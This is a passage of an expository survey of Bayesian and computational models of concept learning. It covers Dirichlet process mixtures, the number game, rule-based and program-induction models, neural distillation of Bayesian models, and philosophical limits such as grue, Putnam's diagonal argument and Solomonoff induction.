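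Anderson had independently found a prior that statisticians already used. They call it the Chinese restaurant process because it can be pictured as customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables and tending to sit where others already are. A larger value of its parameter α makes a customer more likely to take an empty table. Neal pointed out in 1998 that the two priors are identical when α = (1 − c)/c, so c = 0.5 corresponds to α = 1. A mixture model with this prior is called a Dirichlet process mixture, and it has no fixed number of clusters. With α = 1, before anyone has measured an animal, the expected number of clusters is about 5 for 100 animals and between 7 and 8 for 1,000.

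### Order effects

The prior does not depend on the order in which objects arrive. With c = 0.5, a division of five animals into a group of four and a group of one has a probability of 0.05 whether the single animal comes first or last. Yet order affects how people sort objects, and it also affected the predictions that Anderson derived from his model.

In Anderson's case, the order effects come from the algorithm. He could not sum over all partitions, so his algorithm assigns each item to its most probable cluster and never revises the choice. In the example, it puts the fifth animal in a new category and then ignores the 29 per cent probability that the animal belongs with the other four. An early mistake can therefore distort later assignments.

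Sanborn and colleagues replaced this algorithm with two sampling methods from statistics. One of them, Gibbs sampling, starts with some grouping of all the animals, then randomly reassigns each animal in turn to a cluster, with probabilities that depend on how the others are currently grouped. After many rounds, the groupings it produces approximate the posterior. This method suits a learner who has all the photographs to sort at once, but not one who sees them one by one.

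A particle filter assigns animals to categories one at a time. Each particle is one complete grouping of the animals so far, and the filter draws the next animal's category at random according to the posterior probabilities. With a single particle, the fifth animal would start a new category in 71 per cent of runs instead of all of them. The filter comes close to the true posterior when it has many particles, because it then keeps track of several groupings.

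Anderson and Matessa tested order effects by showing 40 people the same 16 items in one of two orders, each of which made a different pair of features stand out in the first eight items. Afterwards, 25 people (63 per cent) divided the items along a feature that their order had emphasised. Anderson's algorithm predicts that everyone will do so. Sanborn and colleagues found the effect in 63 per cent of runs with one particle and 52 per cent with 100 particles. Forty people are too few to distinguish 63 from 52 per cent, but the 15 who did not show the effect are a problem for a deterministic rule.

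Some other data also favour a single particle. In experiments by J. David Smith and Minda, people at first misclassified unusual members of a category and later learned them. Individual runs of Anderson's algorithm did not reproduce this change, because the algorithm kept assigning an unusual item to the cluster that first received it. The single-particle filter did reproduce it, and fitted these data better at all 80 parameter settings. On an older test by Medin and Schaffer, however, Anderson's algorithm correlated better with people's ratings at its best setting, 0.95 against 0.90.

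Each run of a single-particle filter commits to one grouping, but the average over many runs comes close to the posterior. If people do work like such a filter, a group can therefore look Bayesian even when none of its members is. A good fit to people's sorting also doesn't show that Anderson's prior is the right one. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) presents a different theory that explains several classic experiments at least as well as Anderson's model.

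### Spare slots and Bayesian model reduction

Neuroscientists have also modelled unlabelled learning within active inference, a theory of the brain associated with Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent has a generative model of its surroundings and revises its beliefs to reduce variational free energy, a computable upper bound on the negative log probability that the model gives to the observations. The agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy, which favours actions likely to resolve uncertainty or produce observations that match its preferences, which the model also encodes as probabilities.

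*An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* (Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent with eight slots for kinds of animal. Every animal was large or small, grey or colourful, and had wings or gills. A table gave the probability of each feature for each slot. A filled slot might give high probabilities to being large, being grey and having gills, a kind the modellers called a sturgeon, while an empty slot gave all features about the same probability.

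The agent uses an empty slot when the filled slots fit an animal poorly. An empty slot gives any combination of three two-valued features a probability of about 1/8. A slot that already represents minnows (small, grey, gills) gives a sturgeon a probability near zero. So the agent assigns the first sturgeon to the empty slot and adds its features to that slot's counts, which makes the slot a better match for the next sturgeon. During learning, the agent only watched and received no feedback. The experimenters then switched learning off and asked it to name animals.

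When only "sturgeon" was missing, the agent named animals perfectly after about 50 exposures. With two kinds missing, it averaged 98.75 per cent accuracy after 2,000 exposures. With all four birds missing, it reached at least 92.5 per cent in six of eight runs, but in the other two it merged two kinds of bird and stopped at 72.5 per cent. When it had to learn all eight kinds from nothing, it averaged 81 per cent. An agent that could already tell birds from fish did better, reaching at least 93 per cent in seven of eight runs.

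The agent also left a spare slot empty until it needed it. In one simulation, seven of its eight slots already represented kinds of animal, and the eighth stayed empty through 80 trials in which the agent saw only those seven kinds. The agent then saw a hawk 20 times, and the slot filled. But three two-valued features allow exactly eight combinations, so an agent with eight slots could never encounter more kinds of animal than it could represent.

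An agent can also fill too many slots. Bayesian model reduction is a way to find and clear the superfluous ones without repeating the learning. It first fits a full model and then computes how well a simpler one would have explained the same data:

evidence for simpler model / evidence for full model = average of [simpler prior / full prior], taken over the full model's posterior

For example, suppose that the full model has two slots, with a flat prior over the share of animals in the first slot, and that the first ten animals all go into that slot. The full model gives this outcome a probability of only 1/11, because it allows for every possible share. A simpler model with one slot gives it a probability of 1, so the evidence favours the simpler model by 11 to 1.

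Smith and colleagues tested how often this recovers the right number of animals. They showed the agent two to seven kinds, with 250 exposures to each, and ran every case 100 times.

| Kinds shown | Runs with the right number | Most common wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | 6 (31 runs) |
| 6 | 69 | 7 (18 runs) |
| 5 | 80 | 6 (16 runs) |
| 4 | 45 | 5 (30 runs) |
| 3 | 0 | 2 (89 runs) |
| 2 | 0 | 5 (57 runs) |

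With three kinds, the agent usually merged two, for instance treating fish of different sizes as one "colourful fish". With two kinds, one bird and one fish, it always kept four or five slots, several of which meant the same thing. Smith and colleagues argue that this agent would still have named the animals correctly as birds or fish, and that a coarser grouping can be the simpler explanation of the data. They also found that when the agent already knew which features went with which slot, reduction left the right number of slots in every run. So most of the errors probably came from imperfect learning of the features, which the reduction step then relied on.

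The model stayed the same size throughout these simulations. Smith and colleagues call the process "effective" expansion because the agent comes to use more of its eight slots, and they acknowledge that the features are fixed too. Whether filling a prepared slot counts as forming a new concept is a separate question. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* (Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues, 2022) studies concept learning with a deeper hierarchical model. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), the agent has to discover a rule about three coloured balls, and it chooses where to look partly by how much the observation would help it decide between models.

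### A learner that adds categories as it plays

These simulations start from features such as "has wings", but *AXIOM* (2025) applies similar ideas to raw pixels. Its agent, also called AXIOM, learns simple video games without neural networks, using four mixture models. One groups pixels into objects, and another groups objects into types by their colour and shape. A third groups movements into kinds, such as falling or bouncing. The last groups situations by features such as the agent's action and the distance to the nearest object, and predicts the reward and the next kind of movement.

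All four mixtures grow by nearly the same rule as Anderson's algorithm. When a new observation arrives, AXIOM scores how well each component explains it and opens a new component if the best score falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on α and on how well an empty component would explain the observation. The rule is deterministic, and each mixture has a maximum number of components.

AXIOM can also undo some of its decisions. Every 500 frames it tries merging pairs of situations, and keeps a merger if it improves a combined measure of how well the model predicts rewards and movements and how much it still has to learn. Suppose the agent loses points when a ball hits the bottom of the screen on the left, and again when one hits it on the right. At first these are separate situations. After merging them, the agent predicts that it will lose points wherever a ball hits the bottom, including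 places where it has never seen one land.

The developers tested AXIOM against two efficient deep-learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games, with ten runs of 10,000 steps per game. AXIOM had the highest average score in six games and tied for the highest in two. In the other two, Cross and Drive, it scored lower than both agents, although the paper claims it at least matched them in every game. In Hunt, it scored 206, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It needed 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, while BBF needed 6.5 million and DreamerV3 420 million.

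Merging greatly improved the agent's performance in some games. Without it, the agent's score fell from 206 to 48 in Hunt and from 190 to 45 in Gold. But in Cross the agent did better without merging, because early mergers made it explore less.

The comparison favours AXIOM in one respect, because its developer, VERSES AI, designed the games with regularities that mirror physical and causal intuitions. The aim was to test whether building such intuitions into an agent helps. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes AXIOM as built on the assumptions that objects are separate, seldom interact and move in roughly straight segments, as in arcade games. The developers say that having engineered these assumptions themselves is a limitation.

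One experiment shows that the categories AXIOM forms depend on the chosen features. AXIOM still recognised the types of objects when the developers changed their shapes halfway through a game, but when they changed the colours, it created new types and had to relearn how those objects behaved. A person would probably have seen the same ball in a new colour. The developers could fix this by making AXIOM ignore colour, but then they were deciding for it what makes two objects the same type.

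Related research continued through 2025, but VERSES AI (2026) announced in June 2026 that it was discontinuing its AI operations.

### Getting the number of categories wrong

The number of clusters in a fitted Dirichlet process mixture can be a badly wrong estimate of the number of categories in the data, even with unlimited data and components of exactly the right shape. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) considered data from a single bell curve, using a model in which the curve's width was known and only its centre was uncertain. As the data accumulated, the posterior probability that there was just one cluster went to 0.

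With α = 1, the Chinese restaurant process gives probability 1/n to the correct grouping, which puts all n animals together. Each grouping that separates one animal from the rest gets only 1/(n(n − 1)), but there are n of them, so together they get 1/(n − 1), slightly more than the correct grouping.

A cluster of one can explain an ordinary animal almost as well as the large cluster does, so the data do little to rule out groupings that separate one animal from the rest. Miller and Harrison show that these groupings alone keep the probability of a single cluster from settling above about 0.74. Groupings that separate two animals add roughly half as much prior probability, those that separate three add roughly a third as much, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit.

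In a second paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison proved that such models fail to settle on the true number for a wide range of component shapes and for a broader family of priors. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises the result further. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), it is unclear whether the posterior generally settles on a wrong number or moves to ever larger ones, and the original proofs don't cover models that also learn α from the data.

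Despite these results, a Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves can still learn the overall distribution of measurements correctly, because the surplus clusters may be so small that they hardly affect it. The surplus may therefore not matter to someone who only wants to predict the next animal, but the model gives a wrong answer about how many kinds of animal a learner distinguishes. Analysts often discard the tiny clusters, which seems to help, but Miller and Harrison object that these analysts have then abandoned the model and may have no other to justify the result.

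Their own remedy is to put a prior directly on the number of components. Nobile had proved in 1994 that, under general conditions, the posterior then converges to the true number if the components have the shape the model assumes.

Real categories seldom meet that condition. Suppose the snout scores of a single breed are spread evenly over some range, and the model allows only bell curves. The best single curve loses about a quarter of a bit per animal compared with the true distribution. Over 100 animals that adds up to 25 bits, or odds of tens of millions to one in favor of the true distribution. Two curves recover some of this loss, and three recover more. No finite number of bell curves matches an even spread exactly, so with enough animals, adding another curve is always justified. The model then divides a single breed into several categories.

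*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the assumed shapes of the components are even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components goes to 0 as the data grow. More data therefore make the estimate of the number of components worse, even though they improve the forecasts.

*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives a similar warning and adds that some data have no true number of groups. Recordings from an electrode near several neurons do have one, since each signal came from a particular cell, but researchers usually don't know what shape each cell's signals should take. When a network groups photographs without labels, there may be no true number. A claim that it has formed seven categories means little unless the modeller also states which features and group shapes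 the count assumes, and whether the count stays at seven when those shapes change or more photographs are added.

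## Describing concepts built out of simpler ones

A mixture model groups animals whose measurements are similar, but the members of many concepts aren't similar in any obvious way. The powers of two up to 100 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. On a number line, 64 is closer to 63 than to any other number in this list, and no bell curve would pick out just these six. A short rule can pick them out by combining simpler concepts such as "two" and "multiply". A Bayesian model can represent a concept like this if its hypotheses are rules or programs.

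### The number game

The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied such concepts with a task called the number game, described in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (2000). A computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The learner sees a few numbers chosen at random from those the program accepts, and has to judge which others it would accept.

Eight people played, rating 30 numbers in each round. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it was not. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell off gradually and dropped below one half about two or three beyond the smallest and largest examples.

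In Tenenbaum's model, each hypothesis h is a set of numbers. If the program accepts |h| numbers and each example is a random draw from them, any particular number has a probability of 1/|h| of being the first example. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and n examples have the likelihood

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

provided that h contains all of them. Otherwise the likelihood is zero. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. In the "gato" example, it means that three cats would have moved the odds to eight to one.

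There are six powers of two up to 100 and 50 even numbers. The example 16 therefore has a likelihood of 1/6 if the program accepts powers of two and 1/50 if it accepts even numbers, a ratio of 8.3. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is 8.3 to the fourth power, or about 4,800. If these were the only hypotheses and started out equally probable, the probability that the program accepts 10 would fall from 0.11 after one example to 0.0002 after four.

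The size principle alone would lead to absurd answers. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" has only four members, so the same four examples are (6/4)⁴, or about five, times as probable under it as under "powers of two". Nobody gives this answer, and the model avoids it only because Tenenbaum left it out of the hypothesis space. He based the space on earlier analyses of how similar people find the digits 0 to 9, which had found two kinds of grouping, numbers with a common mathematical property and runs of neighbouring numbers. His 5,083 hypotheses were about 30 mathematical sets and every interval between 1 and 100. He divided half the prior probability equally among the mathematical sets and the other half among the intervals, so a mathematical set started out about 150 times as probable as the average interval.

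The model predicts by averaging over hypotheses. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, so the predictions look like a rule. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, many overlapping intervals remain plausible, and averaging over them gives predictions that fall off gradually, like judgements of similarity. The full model's predictions had an R² of 0.91 with people's ratings (1 would be a perfect linear fit). R² dropped to 0.74 without the size principle, and to 0.47 when the model used only the smallest consistent hypothesis instead of averaging. The evidence comes from only eight people, and the model's prior had two adjustable numbers.

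Xu and Tenenbaum found the same sharpening in a word-learning experiment, which Lake's lecture slides *Categories and Concepts* reproduce. When adults heard one Dalmatian called a "fep", they mostly extended the word to other dogs. After hearing three Dalmatians called feps, they extended it only to Dalmatians. The experimenters derived the hypothesis space from the same people's similarity ratings, which is better than inventing it to fit the results. However, they collected the ratings after the word-learning task and asked people to attend to whatever had mattered in it, so the ratings weren't independent of the task.

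The prediction depends on an assumption about sampling, as it did with Hendrickson and colleagues' rectangles. If the experimenter had picked numbers without regard to the program and then reported whether it accepted each one, every hypothesis consistent with the answers would have the same likelihood, so small sets would have no advantage.

### Rules from a grammar

Tenenbaum specified the kinds of hypothesis by hand and chose how to divide the prior among them, but a grammar can do both. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) presents a model called Rational Rules, whose hypotheses combine simple features with "and" and "or". The grammar generates each rule through a series of random choices, and the rule's prior is the probability of generating it.

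Suppose that objects have four features, each with the value 0 or 1. To write the rule "feature 1 is 0", the process starts one alternative and then stops instead of adding another with "or". Within that alternative, it writes one condition and then stops instead of adding another with "and". It also has to pick feature 1 out of four and the value 0 out of two. Goodman and colleagues didn't want to fix the probability p of continuing, so they averaged over all its possible values. The average of p(1 − p) between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so the prior probability of the rule is

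1/6 × 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/288

(The paper prints 0.0017, half of what its formula gives.) The rule "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0" takes many more choices to build, so its prior is only about 1 in 17 million. The shorter rule's prior is about 59,000 times higher.

Data can outweigh the prior's preference for short rules. In a classic experiment by Medin and Schaffer, people learned a category from nine labelled objects. A long rule classifies all nine correctly, while a short one classifies seven. Rational Rules allows for the occasional odd example by multiplying a rule's likelihood by e⁻ᵇ for each object it gets wrong. With b = 1, the short rule's two mistakes divide its likelihood by about 7, which is small compared with its prior advantage. With b = 6, they divide it by about 163,000, and the long rule becomes the most probable one. Going through the nine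 examples several times has the same effect as raising b, so the model moves from simple approximations to exact rules as training continues.

An object either satisfies a rule or doesn't, but the learner is usually unsure which rule is right. An object that satisfies many of the probable rules is given a higher probability of belonging to the category than one that satisfies few, so some members look like better examples than others. On a later version of Medin and Schaffer's experiment, the model's predictions fit people's answers with an R² of 0.98. But Anderson's algorithm, which uses clusters and no rules, also did well on Medin and Schaffer's test, so a close fit to these data is weak evidence that people use rules.

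### Learning to count

Many concepts can't be built from simpler ones using only "and" and "or". *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) models how children learn what number words mean, using short computer programs as hypotheses. Children can recite the words before they understand them. Over roughly a year they learn the meanings of "one", "two", "three" and sometimes "four", one after another. Then, at about three and a half, they work out the rest all at once.

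In the model, the meaning of the number words is a program that takes a set of objects and returns a word. Its primitives, the operations that the learner starts with, include testing whether a set has one, two or three members, removing an object from a set, and finding the next word in the recited list. A program may also call itself. The program for counting is short. If the set has one object, it returns "one". Otherwise, it removes an object, runs itself on what is left, and returns the word after the one that run returned. Given three ducks, it removes one and runs on the remaining two, then removes another and runs on the last duck. The run on one duck returns "one", so the run on two returns "two" and the run on three returns "three".

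The prior is the one from Rational Rules, with an extra penalty (a factor of e²⁵ in the main simulation) for programs that call themselves. At first, a program that handles only sets of up to three does better than the counting program, which calls itself. But the limited program returns nothing for a set of six, so the model treats the word the child hears as random. If there are ten number words, "six" then has a probability of 0.1. The counting program gives "six" a probability of 0.775, allowing for some errors, so each such observation favours counting by nearly eight to one. If the two programs were otherwise equally probable, about 13 observations would make up for the penalty. This takes a while because the simulated learner, like a real child, hears mostly small numbers. The model then goes from knowing a few number words to knowing them all, as children do.

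Piantadosi and colleagues show results for parameter values that give this pattern, then check how much the pattern depends on them. The pattern depends more deeply on the primitives. The same language can express a system in which the words start again after "four", so that five objects are "one" and six are "two". The program for this system is longer than the counting program, so its prior probability is lower. They acknowledge that adding a primitive for remainders after division would substantially change the model's predictions. They leave it out because they see no independent reason to think young children can compute remainders easily. They don't claim that their own primitives are innate, only that children have them by the time they start learning number words.

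In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied program induction, the search for a program that explains the data, to handwritten characters. Their Bayesian model generates characters and can learn a new character from one or a few examples.

### Turning a fragment into a primitive

A learner can also add to its primitives. Goodman and colleagues note that once someone has learned a concept, it could serve as a feature in later ones. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that does this automatically. In its "waking" phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks, guided by a neural network that predicts which components each task is likely to need. In one "sleep" phase, it turns useful fragments of the programs it has found into new primitives. In the other, it generates programs in the enlarged language and trains the neural network on them. When it returns to the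 tasks, it may find programs that were too long for it to find before.

Adding a primitive to a language can raise a program's prior. Suppose a language has eight primitives, all equally probable at each step. Each one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so a program of ten symbols takes 30 bits and has a prior of 2⁻³⁰. If a three-symbol fragment meaning "upright ears and slit pupils" occurs twice in this program, making it a ninth primitive shortens the program to six symbols at log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits each. The program then takes about 19 bits, and its prior rises to about 2⁻¹⁹.

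| Ten-symbol program | Length before | Length after | Effect on its prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the fragment twice | 30 bits | 19.0 bits | about 2,000 times higher |
| Doesn't contain the fragment | 30 bits | 31.7 bits | about 3 times lower |

The new primitive makes some concepts more probable at the expense of others, but it doesn't change which concepts the language can express. Writing the fragment out in full translates any program back into the old language, so no concept goes from zero probability to a positive one. The new primitive can still make search much faster. If it shortens a program from ten symbols to six, the number of strings of that length falls from about a billion in the old language to 531,441 in the new one, so a search that was impractical before may now take seconds.

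A new primitive that abbreviates a combination of simpler ones is one precise way to describe a concept that adds a new feature, like the network's quantity for upright ears. The abbreviation changes how the system generalises, because after the same few examples a system that has it can settle on a different hypothesis from one that doesn't. Which abbreviations a system acquires depends on the tasks it has already solved, so its prior reflects part of its history, unlike a hand-written prior.

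### Bayesian models distilled into networks

People's answers don't always match these models' predictions. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) used neural networks to find where the two differ.

Their method begins with distillation, which is training a network to imitate another model, in this case a Bayesian one. They draw a hypothesis from the prior, generate some examples from it, and train the network to predict whether a further item belongs. Because the network trains on log loss, its outputs should approximate the posterior predictive after enough rounds, without anyone having to compute a posterior. When the network is later given examples of an unfamiliar concept, it adapts by in-context learning while its weights stay fixed. The researchers then train the same network further on people's answers and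 keep the version that best predicts a separate set of answers. The network is a transformer, the type behind modern language models, with about 30 million weights.

Lake and colleagues distilled Tenenbaum's model of the number game into a network using 100,000 artificial rounds. They then tuned the network on human data from Bigelow and Piantadosi's *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game* (2016), which contains 272,700 answers. They used 178 sets of examples for tuning, 26 to choose the best version, and 51 for testing. Before tuning, the network imitated the Bayesian model almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.997 between their outputs on the test sets.

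The table shows how well each model predicted people's answers on those 51 sets. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to all the answers together, so values closer to zero indicate better predictions.

| Model | Correlation with people | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Tenenbaum's Bayesian model | 0.66 | −31,333 |
| Same model, prior fitted to people's answers | 0.67 | −31,419 |
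| Same model, prior and likelihoods fitted | 0.78 | −28,737 |
| Network, distillation only | 0.65 | −31,436 |
| Network, people's answers only | 0.54 | −31,465 |
| Network, distillation and then people's answers | 0.81 | −28,158 |

Fitting the prior hardly helped, even though every hypothesis could have its own probability, so a wrong prior over these hypotheses is unlikely to be the model's main fault. Fitting the likelihoods as well brought the number of parameters to 518,569 and recovered about 82 per cent of the tuned network's advantage in log-likelihood. But this version can give each hypothesis any distribution over the numbers, so the one that started as "even numbers" may no longer mean that. The model still uses Bayes's rule, but it loses the readable concepts that made the original useful, and it still predicts less well than the network.

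Two of the test sets show what the network learned. For 66 and 78, Tenenbaum's Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05, because the size principle favors smaller sets and there are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100 but 50 even numbers. People mostly didn't think of multiples of 6. When Lake and colleagues approximated the tuned network's answers with a weighted mixture of the original hypotheses, "even numbers" got a weight of 0.46. For 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 8" a probability of 0.89, while the mixture gave weights of 0.26 to "multiples of 8", 0.24 to "ending in 8", 0.17 to "even numbers" and the rest to other hypotheses. People also accepted all the numbers in the 80s, which the network failed to predict.

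Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, describes a similar pattern in other data. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples of a concept, people are nearly certain that the concept is powers of two, but they still find 24 plausible and 23 very unlikely. A likelihood ratio of 4,800 in favor of powers of two would give 24 almost no probability.

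The hypothesis "ending in 8" doesn't fit all of the examples 8, 80 and 48, because 80 ends in 0. Tenenbaum's model gives it a likelihood of zero, so its posterior probability is zero under any prior. A likelihood like the one in Rational Rules would allow the hypothesis by treating 80 as an outlier. This result therefore counts against the strict likelihood in Tenenbaum's model, but a different Bayesian model might accommodate it.

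The tuned network also predicted best in three other tasks. One used data from 108 logical concepts, such as "the largest blue object in the set", where it beat all 21 Bayesian models from an earlier study. It also improved on the untuned network for 11 concepts not used in the tuning. The mixtures that best matched its answers contained simpler rules than before tuning. For example, some people accepted any blue object, and the tuned network reproduced this better than the untuned one.

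In another task, people learned made-up words that stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. A common mistake was to give exactly one circle for each word. It accounted for 24 per cent of people's errors, 10 per cent of the untuned network's, and 44 per cent of the network's after it was tuned on 166 people's answers. Tuning therefore made the network more prone to a mistake that people make, but the mistake became a larger share of its errors than of theirs.

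These results are good evidence that the specific Bayesian models Lake and colleagues compared with the network miss regular features of human concepts. They don't show that people's concepts have no Bayesian description, since a different likelihood might do better. The tuned network doesn't provide an alternative explanation either, because the researchers still have to interpret it. They mostly used mixtures of the original hypotheses to do this, and acknowledge that this could miss new hypotheses or changes in the logic of inference. They also say that their two stages are not a theory of how children develop.

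The Bayesian model was still needed, because a network trained only on people's answers did worse than the distilled one in all four tasks, and much worse in two of them. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) had earlier found a similar benefit in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*. They trained a network on 10,000 concepts drawn from the Rational Rules prior, so that it could learn a new concept from a few examples. On the version of Medin and Schaffer's task described above, its answers had an R² of 0.95 with people's, against 0 for a network without this preparation. However, the unprepared network was an easy baseline to beat. It gave the same probability, 0.52, for every object, so it had apparently learned almost nothing from so little training.

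### Language models that propose hypotheses

All these models require someone to choose a formal language for the hypotheses. Ellis uses English instead. A language model proposes concepts in words, such as "powers of two", and each proposal's prior depends on the probability that CodeGen, an open-source language model with 350 million weights, assigns to its wording. Bayes's rule then combines this prior with how well each proposal explains the examples. On the number game, 50 to 100 proposals were enough for a decent fit to people's ratings, even before adjusting the prior to human data.

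Using a language model to propose concepts as English sentences makes the hypothesis space enormous without anyone having to list its contents, but it also makes the prior harder to inspect. Nobody knows exactly what a typical language model was trained on, and the number game appears in standard textbooks, so the training data may include the puzzle together with its answer. A good fit is then less impressive than it would be for a prior fixed without such data. In practice, the hypothesis space is much smaller than the set of all English sentences, because a concept that the language model never proposes gets no weight, however well it would explain the examples.

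Other researchers skip the explicit hypotheses and tune a language model directly on people's answers. The best-known example is Centaur, which was tuned on data from many psychology experiments. This approach lets one model handle many tasks without anyone having to write a Bayesian model first. But Xie and Zhu argue that Centaur may have learned to predict people's next answers from their previous ones without taking the task into account. Lake and colleagues largely avoided this problem by showing their network the correct answers to earlier items instead of people's responses.

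Researchers also still use Tenenbaum's original model as a baseline. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a version of it, with the same mixture of mathematical rules and intervals, to study how people and language models play the number game.

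## Checking whether the concept was in the model from the start

Tenenbaum's model of the number game could learn "powers of two" because he had put that set of numbers in its hypothesis space. Models that generate their hypotheses from a grammar don't need such a list, but the grammar determines in advance which rules they can learn. Critics conclude that Bayesian learning selects concepts rather than creating them.

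The arithmetic is on their side. To condition on evidence E, a learner replaces the probability of each event A with

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

If A has a prior probability of zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule is also zero, and no evidence can raise A's probability. An event that the modeller left out has no probability at all, before or after updating. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, makes this point in a comparison with David Hume's account of how people acquire the idea of causation. Conditioning changes the probabilities of a fixed collection of events, but it doesn't add events or explain what gives them their meaning. Wu concludes that updating alone can't explain where a concept came from, but that a Bayesian theory could include a further process that does.

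### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (not the Goodman of Rational Rules) invented the word "grue" in the 1950s to show that data alone don't determine which concept to use for prediction. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Suppose t is still in the future. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

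The hypotheses that all emeralds are "green" and that all emeralds are "grue" (green if examined before t, otherwise blue) give observations made before t the same likelihood. The ratio of their posteriors therefore equals the ratio of their priors, whether the learner has seen ten emeralds or a million. A prior that prefers short hypotheses can favour "green". For example, in a language with eight equally probable primitives, each symbol takes 3 bits. If the primitives include "green", "blue", "if" and "examined before t", then "green" takes 3 bits and "grue" takes 12, because its definition uses all four. The prior then favours "green" by 2⁹, or 512, to 1.

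But another language could have "grue" as a primitive, along with "bleen", which means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. In that language, "grue" takes 3 bits and "green" takes 12, because "green" has to be defined as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The same preference for short hypotheses then favours "grue" by 512 to 1.

This problem also arises with classifiers, in less fanciful forms. Wu mentions a set of treatments in which colour and ingredient always vary together, so a classifier could fit the data by tracking either. Similarly, if all of a shelter's cat pictures were taken indoors and all its dog pictures outdoors, "cat" and "indoors" would fit the labels equally well. A few pictures of cats in the garden would settle that question, just as an emerald examined after t would settle Goodman's. But there will always be other pairs of concepts that agree on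 all the data seen so far, and only the prior can favour one concept in such a pair over the other.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

A modeller can add more hypotheses, but in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable learner can include enough to detect every pattern a program could generate. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define, once and for all, how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) recounts that Putnam took Carnap's aim to be a universal learning machine, which should be computable and eventually detect any such pattern. Putnam proved that no method based on probabilities like Carnap's can meet both conditions.

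The proof takes any computable rule for predicting the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s and constructs a string on which the rule fails:

1. Compute the probability that the rule gives to a 1 in the next position.
2. If it is above 0.5, write 0. Otherwise, write 1.
3. Show the rule the new symbol and go back to step 1.

A program can generate this string by running the learner and outputting whichever symbol the learner gives the lower probability. But the learner never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 0.5, no matter how much of the string it has processed.

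For example, a learner might treat the string as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with a flat prior over the bias. After n symbols, k of them 1s, it gives the next symbol a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so the construction makes the first symbol 1. The probability rises to 2/3, so the second symbol is 0. The next two probabilities are 1/2 and 3/5, and the string continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The pattern is simple, but the learner can't predict it because its hypothesis space contains only coins. The modeller could add "alternating" as a hypothesis, but the construction would then produce a different string that the improved learner fails to predict.

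Carnap was unimpressed by some of the patterns that Putnam expected a learner to find, such as a law on which the prime-numbered positions are red. He wanted to consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. The alternating string obeys such a law, so the pattern that a simple learner misses may be ordinary. A more capable learner is likely to miss a stranger pattern, because the program that generates the pattern contains the whole learner. Putnam's result therefore guarantees that every computable model misses some pattern, but not that a trained network would learn any of the patterns it misses.

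Putnam thought science avoids the problem because scientists keep proposing theories. His alternative method uses the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and it finds any true computable hypothesis that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg objects that this compares a general scheme with a specific method. Once a computable rule fixes which hypotheses are proposed and in what order, Putnam's construction defeats his own method too.

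### Solomonoff induction

The limiting case is a Bayesian learner that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it mathematically precise. In its simplest form, the probability of the data x is a weighted sum

P(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

where the μs are all the probability distributions that a program can compute, and each weight is above zero. The sum is at least as large as any single term, so P(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i. Taking logarithms, the learner's total log loss is at most −log₂ wᵢ bits more than that of hypothesis i, however long the data go on. If the right hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻³⁰, the learner pays at most 30 bits for not having known it at the start.

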